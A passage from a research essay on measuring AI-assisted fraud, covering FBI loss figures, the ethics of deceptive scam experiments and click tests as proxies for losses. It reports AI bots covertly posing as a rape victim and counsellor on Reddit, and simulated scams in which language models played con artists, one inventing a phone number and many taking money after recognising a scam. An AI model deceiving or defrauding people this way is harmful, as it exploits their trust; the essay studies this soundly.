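| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| AI-related, of any type | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

Phishing accounts for 19% of complaints but only 1% of losses. This seems to support the critics of click tests, although the 1% probably understates phishing's importance. A phishing email can be the first step in a business email compromise, in which criminals use a hacked or imitated business account to redirect payments, and the loss may then be recorded in that category instead.

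The FBI's report counts AI-related complaints separately for the first time. They make up 2% of complaints and 4% of losses ($893 million). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of those losses came from investment scams, and that the FBI says the AI totals may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether an AI wrote the messages they received. But some complaints may mention AI only because the scam offered an AI trading product, and the $893 million includes money that the same criminals would have stolen without AI.

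The trend is also hard to interpret. Reported losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and by 21%, 33% and 26% in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Percentage growth has therefore been slower since ChatGPT appeared, but the dollar increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest of the five, at more than $4 billion each. Neither comparison isolates AI's effect, because other things changed too. For example, the FBI says that one of its operations against cryptocurrency investment scams has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

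British figures have the same limitation. Mai and colleagues cite annual losses of £106 million to romance fraud and average losses of more than £10,000 when criminals impersonate a chief executive, but neither figure separates out the cases that involved AI.

All these totals also omit victims who never report. Estimates meant to include them can be worse. Herley, in *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong*, attributes widely quoted figures for cybercrime losses to "absurdly bad statistical methods". The FBI's totals come from complaints, but an increase can mean more fraud, larger losses per fraud or more people reporting it.

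### Waiting for the losses

Researchers who test scams on people reply that loss statistics arrive after the harm. The FBI first counted AI separately in its 2025 figures, which it published in April 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Researchers can send a new model's emails to volunteers within weeks of its release, when developers and banks still have time to respond. Trials with novice attackers could be just as quick, but researchers have run few.

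Today's limits on criminals may also be temporary. Florêncio and Herley accept that reducing password theft would reduce fraud if stolen passwords became scarcer than money mules. Gressel and colleagues expect AI to become cheaper than trafficked workers, and loss statistics from before that change would be of little use in predicting it.

This reply justifies early testing, but not treating clicks as a measure of criminals' profits. Heiding and colleagues plan to study what happens after people click, including how often a click leads to a successful attack. That could give their cost model a measured conversion rate to replace the one they borrowed from marketing.

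## The case against deceiving people for scam research

Researchers who test scams on real people usually have to mislead them. Critics object that this uses people for a purpose they never agreed to. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) quotes the Oxford bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou, who accepts some deception in research of high social value but defends informed consent "because it underpins respect for persons". On this view, stopping the scam before anyone pays doesn't remove the main wrong, because the researchers have already exploited the person's trust.

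Deception can also shame or frighten people and reduce their trust in institutions. A student who has fallen for a fake email from university researchers may be slower to believe the university's next genuine security warning. The participants suffer these harms, while most of the benefit goes to others. If the researchers learn only that people can be deceived, which everybody knew, the benefit is also small. Experiments that compare two ways of deceiving people are easier to defend, since nobody could have known the result beforehand.

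Deception may be permissible even if it is harmful. Akbulut and colleagues, who had a model manipulate participants in their own study, call the process harm of manipulation *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it.

### Where to draw the line

The strictest rule would ban deception altogether. Researchers could still show people scams openly and ask for their reactions, or study criminals and losses, but they could never observe someone who believes a scam is genuine.

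A milder rule would permit only authorised deception, in which participants agree beforehand, in general terms, to be deceived. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which people talked to an AI with a hidden incentive. A review board approved the experiment, and the researchers avoided illegal or extreme subjects and revealed the incentive at the end. Gressel and colleagues told participants that both of their chat partners were people. Under this rule, they would first have needed participants to agree that some of what they heard might be false.

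The most permissive rule would forbid only covert tests on people who never signed up for research. It would allow cover stories for volunteers, but not the unannounced scam calls that Tu and colleagues made to 3,000 people at a university. The two best-known disputes are about experiments that broke even this rule.

### Phishing students in their friends' names

In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University sent students emails that seemed to come from their friends (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005, *Social Phishing*). The researchers had collected friendships from social network sites and matched the names to the university's address book. Each email linked to a website outside the university that asked for the student's university password. The site checked the password against the university's login system without storing it, then displayed a message about an overloaded server.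 Some students came back and entered their passwords more than 80 times.

Of the 487 students who received an email that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) who received the same email from an invented person at the university.

The university's Human Subjects Committee had waived the usual consent requirement. Its chair, Peter Finn, explained what it considered in the Indiana Daily Student's *'Phishing' experiment attracts national debate about ethics of study* (2005). The committee asked whether the risk exceeded what students faced every day, whether the experiment needed surprise, how the lack of consent would affect students, and whether the researchers would debrief them properly.

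Those questions mostly concern the people who received the emails, but 810 of the 1,731 participants were students whose names the researchers had used as senders. One of them, Rebecca Shakespeare, heard from a friend that her account was sending strange messages. She called the university's help desk, where staff didn't know about the experiment and suggested a virus. "I feel kind of used," she said in the Indiana Daily Student's *Students go 'phishing' for user info* (2005). Jagatic and colleagues concede that some senders may have needlessly changed their passwords or installed antivirus software near the end of the semester.

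Stopping at the password protected the recipients' accounts but did nothing for the senders. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare such research with medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The doctors must also guard against the infection spreading to anyone else. By that standard, the Indiana committee should have given the senders as much thought as the recipients.

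Jagatic and colleagues count 30 complaints to the campus support centre and seven requests to withdraw. They also report that most of the 440 posts on a blog they opened for feedback supported the experiment. Some posts called for the university to fire or expel the researchers. The blog is poor evidence of what participants thought. When it had just over 40 comments, the student newspaper described most of them as furious. The technology site Slashdot then linked to it and outsiders joined in, some to attack the students who had complained. Nobody who posted admitted to having fallen for the email, as 349 students had.

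The Indiana Daily Student editorial *Students make easy bait* (2005) accepted that a specific warning would have made the data worthless. It suggested emailing all students that they might become subjects of such experiments and giving them a way to decline. That comes close to authorised deception, although not opting out is a weaker form of consent than agreeing. The later phone experiment by Harris and colleagues suggests that such general notice need not ruin the test.

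### Secret bots in a debating forum

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly answered posts there with AI-written comments.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unsigned summary, describes three versions of the AI. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's probable gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. A third was trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the software generated 16 drafts and selected the one that another model judged best. The team says a researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

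The personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those in the forum's own style 9%, compared with 3% for comments by ordinary users. The team concluded that AI could be far more persuasive than people, but the 3% covers every direct reply users wrote, however careless, while each AI comment was the best of 16. The team also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts it had answered because they were no longer online. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, added one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

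Besides hiding its use of AI, the team used accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing ‘Formal Legal Demands’ Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

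The university's ethics committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging". According to the university's statement to 404 Media, the committee advised the team to justify its approach better, tell participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The team told participants nothing during the experiment and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, but wrote in its summary that the committee had approved the study. The forum's moderators, quoted by Search Engine Journal, say the team also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. The university argues that the researchers are responsible because the lead researcher left the university in September 2024, before starting the experiment, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

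The team informed the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment. The moderators, who said they would have refused permission, told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but called the study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules", in a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called their conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands.

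At first the university formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Within days of the disclosure, the researchers decided not to publish, and they later issued a fuller apology. The ethics committee said it would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities before researchers experimented on them.

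Much of the criticism concerned damage to the forum. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. The moderator Logan MacGregor, who valued the forum as "a safe human place", told Ho that he felt violated, though he thought the researchers meant well and were right to worry about AI. Neither opposes all such research. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but defend public-interest experiments that researchers conduct openly.

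The Zurich team replied that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they don't suspect persuasion. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that researchers can learn a lot without secretly entering a public forum. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had consented to take part but didn't know whether their partner was human. The AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

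*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) gave some of its 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The result supports the Zurich team's premise, because covert influence in everyday use had a very different effect from open persuasion. But Kalla tested covert influence by using a chatbot built for the experiment, not by impersonating members of an existing community.

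### Employers who phish their own staff

Employers deceive far more people than researchers do. Proofpoint's clients alone sent their staff millions of test scams in one year. Because these exercises count as training, they usually don't need a research board's approval, and staff can't decline to take part.

Employers have a better claim to run such tests than outsiders do, because they are responsible for the data their staff handle. But they also have power over the people they test. In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy apologised after sending staff a test email that promised a $650 holiday bonus. Criminals would use the same lure, but the employer decides whether staff receive a bonus, so employees caught this way have reason to resent their employer as well as to distrust their email.

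The sender's apparent authority also complicates the results. Jagatic and colleagues cite a test at West Point, the American military academy, in which 80% of 400 cadets clicked a link about their grades in an email from a fictitious colonel. Cadets learn to obey colonels, so the test may have measured obedience as much as gullibility.

Research that uses a workplace exercise adds little deception if the employer would have run the exercise anyway, but the staff still have no choice about taking part. The Braunschweig study is easier to defend than the Dutch ministry's because it gave people advance notice of the test, although notifying people is not the same as asking for their consent.

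### Simulated victims

Researchers can avoid deceiving anyone by having one language model play the scammer and another the victim. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another that has supposedly just received $100. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* covers 18,648 simulated dialogues, spread almost evenly over ten kinds of fraud, from fake investments to police impersonation.

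In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) simulated a common scam on marketplace websites. Each of ten models played both a seller, who offered free patio furniture but asked for a $70 delivery fee in advance, and a buyer with one of four personalities. Squire ran 1,200 conversations for about $18, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 of them (61%).

The table leaves out conversations in which the seller refused to run the scam or stopped to warn the buyer.

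| Buyer | What would persuade them, according to their instructions | Paid in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | The name of an account to pay | 89% |
| Progressive | An account, a delivery date within a day or two, and consistent terms | 87% |
| Cautious | The same, plus one reassurance, such as paying half on delivery | 92% |
| Guarded | An account, plus signs of a traceable person, such as a phone number or full name | 21% |

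These rates largely follow from the instructions. Squire told sellers to offer a split payment if the buyer hesitated, and told the cautious buyer that a split payment would be reassuring. The guarded buyer's instructions ruled out a split payment but recommended a phone number. The model Kimi invented a phone number in 16 conversations with guarded buyers and received payment in all 16.

Simulated people can be more or less gullible than real ones, depending on the instructions the researcher writes for them. Changing a few sentences in the simulated buyers' instructions cut the share who paid from 92% to 21%. Squire calls the buyers "persuadable by design" and does not present the rates as estimates for humans. The instructions also mentioned a "simulation harness", which may have made the buyers more cooperative.

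Some of the models' mistakes were also ones a person wouldn't make. Meta's model Muse sometimes stopped selling and warned the buyer about the scam. In 35 conversations, the AI buyer reasoned that such a warning was an attempt to hijack its instructions, whereas a human buyer who ignored the warning would have a different reason.

No published study appears to have compared simulated and real victims of the same scam. The Braunschweig experiment would make this comparison possible. Researchers could give language models the same emails, along with anonymised descriptions of the recipients, and see whether the models also clicked on tailored emails about 1.8 times as often as on generic ones. For estimating uplift, matching that ratio would matter more than matching the exact click rates. But this test would still rely on data from people researchers had deceived. Anyone who rejects all deception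 would have no way to check whether a simulation of a new scam resembled real behaviour.

Simulations are much better at showing what the scammer's model will do. Grok refused to run Squire's scam in all 120 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually played the seller but agreed to payment on delivery. In 133 conversations across the ten models, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages and took the money anyway. Developers can use these results to decide whether a model needs better safeguards, without knowing how many humans would have paid.

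AI can also play the victim in conversations with real criminals. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system that does this on a large scale, with human oversight. Such a system shows what scammers say and ask for, but not how often the public would comply. It also raises an ethical problem, because some of the people it deceives may be trafficked workers like those Gressel and colleagues interviewed.

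### The reply that criminals already do this

Criminals test scams on the public every day without stopping early or explaining themselves afterwards. Filippo Menczer, one of the Indiana professors, defended the 2005 experiment as an attempt to stay "one step ahead of the bad guys". His colleague Markus Jakobsson argues in The EDU Ledger's *University sets lure to find depths of online security threats* that surveys can't replace such tests because victims feel stigmatised. The Indiana blog, where nobody admitted to being fooled, supports his claim. The university also used the results in a campaign warning students that phishing could seem to come from friends.

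This reply shows that one more fake email adds little risk to an ordinary inbox and that defenders can use what they learn from it, but it doesn't justify a university doing whatever criminals do. People expect criminals to lie to them, but one Indiana student, Lisa Aigner, complained that a group connected with her own university "took my trust and threw it out the window".

Defenders of covert tests also need to show that no gentler method would have worked. Sen and colleagues note that medical challenge studies must meet this standard by documenting failed attempts to use other methods. The Zurich team would struggle to meet it, because OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, without posting in the forum. That method couldn't show whether a live user would award a delta, but it could have shown a team whether profiling was promising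 enough to justify asking the moderators for a trial.

The Indiana researchers have a stronger case, since their result depended on surprise and they had no earlier data to draw on. But only the recipients had to be surprised. The researchers could have asked the senders for permission to use their names, though word might then have spread.

Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz say that ethics and accuracy conflict in phishing experiments, because a test is accurate only if people perceive it as they would a real attack. Authorised deception, in which volunteers know that they may be misled, is less accurate. That loss may be tolerable for measuring uplift, because the volunteers will probably be warier of every message, whether an AI or a human wrote it. Covert tests are easiest to justify when that wariness would affect one kind of message much more than the other. Researchers can look for such a difference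 by varying how much notice they give consenting volunteers.

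## Does an early stopping point predict real loss?

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram instructed volunteers to give another person electric shocks of up to 450 volts for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and many became severely distressed. For decades afterwards, review boards discouraged researchers from repeating the experiment. In 2006 Jerry Burger ran part of it, which he reported in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). He stopped every session at 150 volts, when participants first heard the other person protest and demand to be released. Miller calls this the "150-volt solution" in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)* and thinks it could revive research on obedience.

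Burger could choose 150 volts as his stopping point because Milgram had let people continue past it. In the version of the experiment that Burger copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went to 450. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Burger describes 150 volts as something of a "point of no return". In his repetition, 70% of participants were prepared to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. If 79% of that group would also have continued to the end, about 55% of all his participants would have given the maximum shock, compared with the 65% Milgram observed.

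The 55% estimate is uncertain, partly because the 79% is based on only 33 people. The 95% interval for the 79% runs from about 62% to 89%, which puts the estimate between 43% and 62%. The estimate also assumes that people who pass 150 volts today would then behave like Milgram's participants. Burger ran another condition in which participants first watched someone else refuse to continue, and this did not significantly reduce the share who were prepared to go on. Because the 79% comes from people who had seen nobody refuse, applying it to this condition assumes that the refusal would not have affected participants later, as the shocks grew stronger.

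Anyone who infers losses from clicks makes a similar assumption, that AI affects who clicks but not what they do next. Burger had Milgram's complete results for one condition to draw on, but fraud researchers mostly lack complete results for any condition.

### When a click can stand in for a loss

Medical researchers call a substitute of this kind a surrogate endpoint. For example, a trial of a heart drug might measure cholesterol because waiting for heart attacks would take years. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Meeting this strict criterion requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome.

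Let Z be the treatment (an AI-written or a baseline email), S the surrogate (whether the person clicks) and T the true outcome (whether the person loses money). The central condition is then:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know whether someone clicked, learning that an AI wrote the email should not change our estimate of the chance that they lose money. The surrogate (clicking) must also carry information about the outcome (losing money), so P(T | S) must differ from P(T). Molenberghs (2002) notes that conditions of this kind match Prentice's definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary. Clicking and paying are binary, but the amount lost is not. Molenberghs adds that the criteria are hard to verify. Checking them requires the true outcome for both treatments, which researchers who use a surrogate usually don't have.

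A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome is not enough to show that improving the surrogate will improve the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these were more likely to die. The treatment did suppress them, but two of the drugs harmed patients in another way. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients given one of these two drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients given a placebo.

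An AI-written email could raise clicks without raising losses. It might attract people who are curious about an offer but would never type a password into an unfamiliar page. It might also promise something so specific that people leave when the linked page doesn't match. AI could also raise losses without affecting clicks, by answering the target's doubts later in the scam.

### Calculating the loss

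For a scam in which the target clicks, discloses data and then pays, the expected loss per recipient is:

expected loss = P(click) × P(disclose | click) × P(pay | disclose) × average amount paid

AI can change any of the four terms, and a test that stops at the click measures only the first. The ratio of losses with AI to baseline losses is the product of the ratios for the four terms, so it equals the click ratio only if the other three multiply to 1.

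Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 emails of each kind. AI raises the click rate from 4% to 10%, but the share of clickers who pay falls from 20% to 10%:

| | Baseline | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 400 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Disclose data | 200 (50% of clickers) | 400 (40% of clickers) | 2 |
| Pay | 80 (40% of those who disclosed) | 100 (25% of those who disclosed) | 1.25 |

Victims rise from 0.8% of recipients to 1.0%, so the true uplift is 1.25, half the 2.5 measured by clicks. The AI emails get 600 more people to click but only 20 more to pay. If the average payment also fell by a fifth, the criminal would earn no more than before. If fewer than 8% of the people who clicked on the AI emails paid, there would be fewer victims than in the baseline, although a click test would still show an uplift of 2.5.

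The error can also go the other way. Suppose AI barely improves the opening email but takes over the conversation once the target has disclosed some data. It is patient, always available and good at explaining away problems, so more people pay, and they pay more:

| | Baseline | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| Disclose data | 200 (50% of clickers) | 250 (50% of clickers) | 1.25 |
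| Pay | 40 (20% of those who disclosed) | 100 (40% of those who disclosed) | 2.5 |
| Average payment | $1,000 | $3,000 | 3 |
| Total loss | $40,000 | $300,000 | 7.5 |

Moving the stopping point from the click to the password would not help here, because the ratio is 1.25 at both. Researchers would have to observe the conversation itself, as Gressel and colleagues tried to do when they measured whether people installed a harmless app after a week of chat. The formula also covers only one recipient, so it leaves out any increase in the number of people a criminal can target.

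### From the click to the password

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) provides the best evidence on whether AI changes what people do after they click. In this experiment, the security team at a large American university sent 9,129 employees test emails that appeared to come from colleagues or university offices. GPT-4 wrote half of the emails, and a communications professional wrote the other half from the same instructions. The lures were a supervisor's request about professional development, an offer of glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse, and a job offer. The team recorded who clicked and who then entered data on the fake page, but did not store what they typed.

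| Lure | Author | Clicked | Entered data | Share of clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | Human | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 164 (10.6%) | 49% |
| | AI | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) | 165 (11.1%) | 52% |
| Eclipse glasses | Human | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 40 (2.5%) | 38% |
| | AI | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) | 62 (4.2%) | 41% |
| Job offer | Human | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 18 (1.2%) | 26% |
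| | AI | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) | 14 (0.9%) | 19% |
| All | Human | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 222 (4.8%) | 44% |
| | AI | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) | 241 (5.4%) | 44% |

Here, clicks were a good surrogate for data entry. About 44% of clickers entered data whether a human or an AI had written the email, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 5 percentage points in the human's favour to 7 in the AI's. The AI's overall advantage was therefore similar at both stopping points, with an AI-to-human ratio of 1.11 for clicks and 1.13 for data entry. For the eclipse glasses, the only lure with a significant difference in clicks, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.67.

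However, the researchers had edited the human's emails to match the AI's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. The two versions differed mainly in wording, which people have probably stopped thinking about by the time they reach the login page. A criminal could also use AI to choose a better pretext or to find out who the target's supervisor is.

The pretext strongly affected what people did after clicking. With both authors' emails combined, the supervisor's request drew 4.6 times as many clicks per recipient as the job offer, but 10.3 times as many people entered data. Measuring only clicks would have understated the gap between these lures by more than half. The same problem could affect the Braunschweig experiment, where the tailored and generic emails also used different pretexts. Among people with public information, tailored emails drew 1.8 times as many clicks, but the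 ratio for passwords could have been much higher or lower.

Stopping even earlier, at opened emails, would have misleadingly favored the human. Significantly more people opened the human's job offer (54.7%) than the AI's (47.4%), but the AI's version drew slightly more clicks.

The share of people who continue after clicking also varies between workplaces. At the Dutch ministry, about two-thirds of untrained employees who clicked then gave a password. In a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company, 32.1% clicked on at least one link or attachment and 25.4% did something dangerous, such as submitting a password, at least once, according to Bitdefender. Those figures accumulate over many emails, so they can't be compared directly with the share who continue after a single click.

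### From the password to the money

The best evidence for the later steps comes from real frauds. Journalists at NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, obtained seven months of records from users of Magic Cat, a program that criminals rent to run fake websites. Gundersen, Husebye and colleagues (2026) explain that the target receives a text message with a link to a site that asks for card details and then for a code from the target's bank. The code lets the criminal add the card to a digital wallet on his own phone and spend without a PIN.

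The records contained 959,000 card numbers. The journalists discarded those that failed a standard arithmetic check or lacked a valid security code, which left 884,000. Figures for New Zealand come from interest.co.nz.

| | Worldwide | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the link | 13.1 million | Over 59,000 |
| Gave valid card details | 884,000 (6.7% of clickers) | 10,755 (18% of clickers) |
| Also gave the bank's code | Not reported | 1,410 (2.4% of clickers) |

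With the same software, the share of clickers who gave card details was 2.7 times as high in New Zealand as worldwide. Some of this gap may come from counting clicks as people. Gundersen and colleagues treat each of the 13.1 million records as a person, but heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages* describes them as clicks, and one person can click several times. Even so, a researcher who estimated stolen cards from clicks using a single worldwide rate could be badly wrong about a particular country.

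The share of people who went on from giving card details to giving the code was more consistent. About 13% of New Zealanders who gave card details also gave the code, compared with about 11% of Norwegians (just over 2,000 of 19,000). A test that stopped at the card details would have counted eight or nine times as many victims as one that stopped at the code.

Gundersen and colleagues then asked a Norwegian bank, SpareBank 1 SMN, to check the stolen cards against its own records. The bank found suspicious transactions on very many of them and gave the journalists an anonymised list of amounts and shops. Criminals had charged one card 12 times in ten minutes and taken 50,000 kroner, about $5,000. The journalists do not report what share of the cards lost money, so we cannot calculate how often a click led to a loss.

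Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, come closer to tracing the full sequence from phishing visit to fraud. They worked with a large financial company that phishers often impersonate. Many fake pages loaded images from the company's real website or sent victims back there, so the company could see the visits and recognise some of its customers. Of the customers it recognised between October 2018 and September 2019, 7.42% later had a fraudulent transaction on their account, on average about five days after the visit.

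The 7.42% rate reported by Oest and colleagues is close to the top of the range of marketing rates (0.6% to 7.9%) that Heiding and colleagues used to estimate how many clicks lead to a payment. But the two rates measure different things, since a thief with a password can make the transaction without persuading the victim to pay. The company may also have refunded the money. Oest and colleagues couldn't follow visitors whom the company didn't recognise, so their count of victims is a lower bound. They consider the 7.42% rate a lower bound too, but the rate among unrecognised visitors could be higher or lower. Some customers would also have suffered fraud without visiting the page, and the company prevented other losses by securing accounts during the study.

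Oest and colleagues' data also support the idea that later steps predict loss better. Customers who loaded more pages of the fake site than average and then returned to the company's real site were about ten times as likely to suffer a fraudulent withdrawal. The researchers think these customers had probably completed several forms, giving more personal information on each.

These are the nearest equivalent to Milgram's full results, but they can't show whether AI's uplift in clicks leads to an uplift in losses. If 7.42% of people who click become victims, the Braunschweig click rates of 10.4% for AI-tailored emails and 5.9% for generic ones imply that 0.77% and 0.44% of recipients become victims. The ratio is still 1.8 because we multiplied both click rates by the same number. To test the ratio, researchers would need to measure the share of clickers who become victims separately for each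 kind of email.

### Experiments that stop later

Researchers can move the stopping point closer to the loss without anyone losing money. Yahoo's security team judges phishing tests by how many employees give up their passwords, which is what attackers want (Yahoo, 2021). The team makes its emails as tempting as it realistically can and treats a high click rate as part of the set-up rather than the result.

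In *When Trust Overrides Caution*, Lukins, Chitare and colleagues (2025) tested members of the public at Northumbria University. Each participant received a tailored email that seemed to come from someone they knew and led to a fake website. Thirteen of 20 people aged 18 to 25 (65%) entered personal information, as did 19 of 21 people aged 65 or over (90%). With so few people, the difference between the age groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

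Overall, 78% of participants disclosed data. They had to reach the site to do this, so at least 78% of those who reached it disclosed data, far more than the 44% at the American university. Some participants noticed warning signs but dismissed them because they didn't believe a criminal could impersonate someone they knew. So a click may be a good proxy for disclosure when the email appears to come from a friend. But the study had no baseline email, so it doesn't show whether AI would change that.

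In the fake government scam around Chicago, the share of people who fell for it varies more than sixfold depending on which response counts. Yu and colleagues report that 203 of 644 older people (31.5%) answered a call or rang the number they had received. About half of these, or 16.4% of the total, count as "conversions", which include people who merely talked without scepticism. Of the total, 12% shared personal information, and just under 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

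Ringing the number took more effort than answering a call, and 12 of the 17 people who rang converted, compared with 94 of the 186 who answered. Yu and colleagues conclude that people who call in are more vulnerable. That is plausible, but with only 17 callers the difference could be chance. The researchers' caller also avoided the high-pressure tactics that most fraudsters use. Even a late stopping point can therefore understate the harm if researchers leave out the persuasion that would normally precede it.

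Researchers at the University of Florida have tested people's responses to simulated phishing emails at home. For *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, they sent emails to 100 younger and 58 older people over 21 days and recorded clicks with a browser plug-in. Of these people, 43% fell for at least one email. In the later study, *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, they sent 182 people 60 emails each over 30 days. Each person got one point for ever opening an email, one for ever clicking a link and one for ever submitting information, and the researchers added these into a single score. The score is suited to finding out who is vulnerable, but it treats the step from opening to clicking as equal to the step from clicking to submitting information. Separate counts of each action would have been more useful for estimating losses.

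### Whether people who fail a test become victims

If a simulated scam measures real vulnerability, people who fall for it should lose money to fraud more often than people who don't. Few researchers have checked, and their results are weak or negative.

The Florida researchers also had their 182 participants rate 40 emails for suspiciousness in a laboratory test. People who were worse at telling phishing from safe emails were more susceptible to the simulated phishing emails at home, but the correlation was only −0.21, so the laboratory test accounted for about 4% of the variation in behaviour at home. This weak correlation is another reason to prefer covert tests to ratings, but it doesn't show whether either predicts actual fraud.

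Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, found no relationship between people's scores on a similar task and security problems on their own computers, including malicious software, files and web addresses. Computers can become infected in many ways that don't involve email, so even a good measure of phishing vulnerability might predict these problems poorly. People's ability to judge emails in a test may also differ from how they behave when they aren't expecting one.

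Yu and colleagues asked their participants about past fraud. Of the people who converted, 6.7% said they had been victims, compared with 12.6% of those who engaged sceptically and 8.5% of those who didn't engage. The differences could easily be chance (p = 0.30), and only seven people who converted reported past fraud. If the pattern is real, it might mean that victims learn to be suspicious, or that the people most easily deceived don't realise it has happened. Under either explanation, the simulated scam could still predict future losses, so past victimisation is a poor way to check whether it does.

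Another difficulty is that a test can't do much to distinguish future victims from everyone else if almost everyone fails it. In the laboratory study *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults*, 181 of 193 people (94%) entered their login details on fake sites. Of the 12 who refused, four said they had been phishing victims before, which again fits the idea that experience makes people warier.

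Victims' own reports can be unreliable. NRK's journalists telephoned 259 Norwegians from the Magic Cat records and spoke to 140. Many denied having been deceived, even though the criminals' list contained their correct names, addresses and card details. A study that relied on asking people whether they had lost money would have counted them as safe.

Even a strong link between clicking and later fraud would not be enough to satisfy Prentice's criterion. Trusting people might click more and lose more money, whoever writes the email, while the extra clicks that AI produces might all come from cautious people who leave at the next page. The link would show that a click test can identify vulnerable people, but not that it measures how much AI adds to their losses.

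### What banks and platforms could measure

No single organisation sees the whole sequence. Email providers know which messages arrived and who clicked, impersonated companies can sometimes see who visited a fake page, and banks know about payments and refunds. Oest and colleagues note that these organisations tend to guard their data closely, partly to protect victims' privacy. But their study and NRK's suggest that a bank could match the data itself and release only anonymised results.

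To calibrate a click test, researchers would need five figures for each type of scam, with and without AI: how many people received the message, clicked, disclosed data and paid, and how much they lost after refunds. Separating AI scams from the rest is the hardest part, because banks can't tell whether AI wrote a message, and gangs that use AI may also be better organised. The most convincing comparison would come from the records of a gang that sent AI-written templates and older ones to similar people during the same weeks.

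Banks also hold data on truncated harm that occurs outside experiments. When a bank blocks a suspicious payment, as one did for the retired physician in Heiding and Lermen's study, the customer has already decided to pay and chosen an amount, but the money stays in the account. If banks recorded how each customer first met the scammer, researchers could estimate the last two terms of the loss formula without deceiving anyone. Blocked payments are not a random sample of frauds, so researchers would have to combine them with the payments that went through.

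Another approach is to follow participants over time, as the Florida researchers recommend. They suggest using public records to get around underreporting, and expect machine learning to help predict the risk of fraud, for instance from irregularities in bank transactions. Volunteers in a phishing test could agree to let their bank tell researchers about any fraud over the following year. Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 11% of people click, and 10% of clickers but only 5% of the others lose money within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,700 participants, 25 times as many as in Heiding and Lermen's study. Comparing AI with a baseline this way would take many more.

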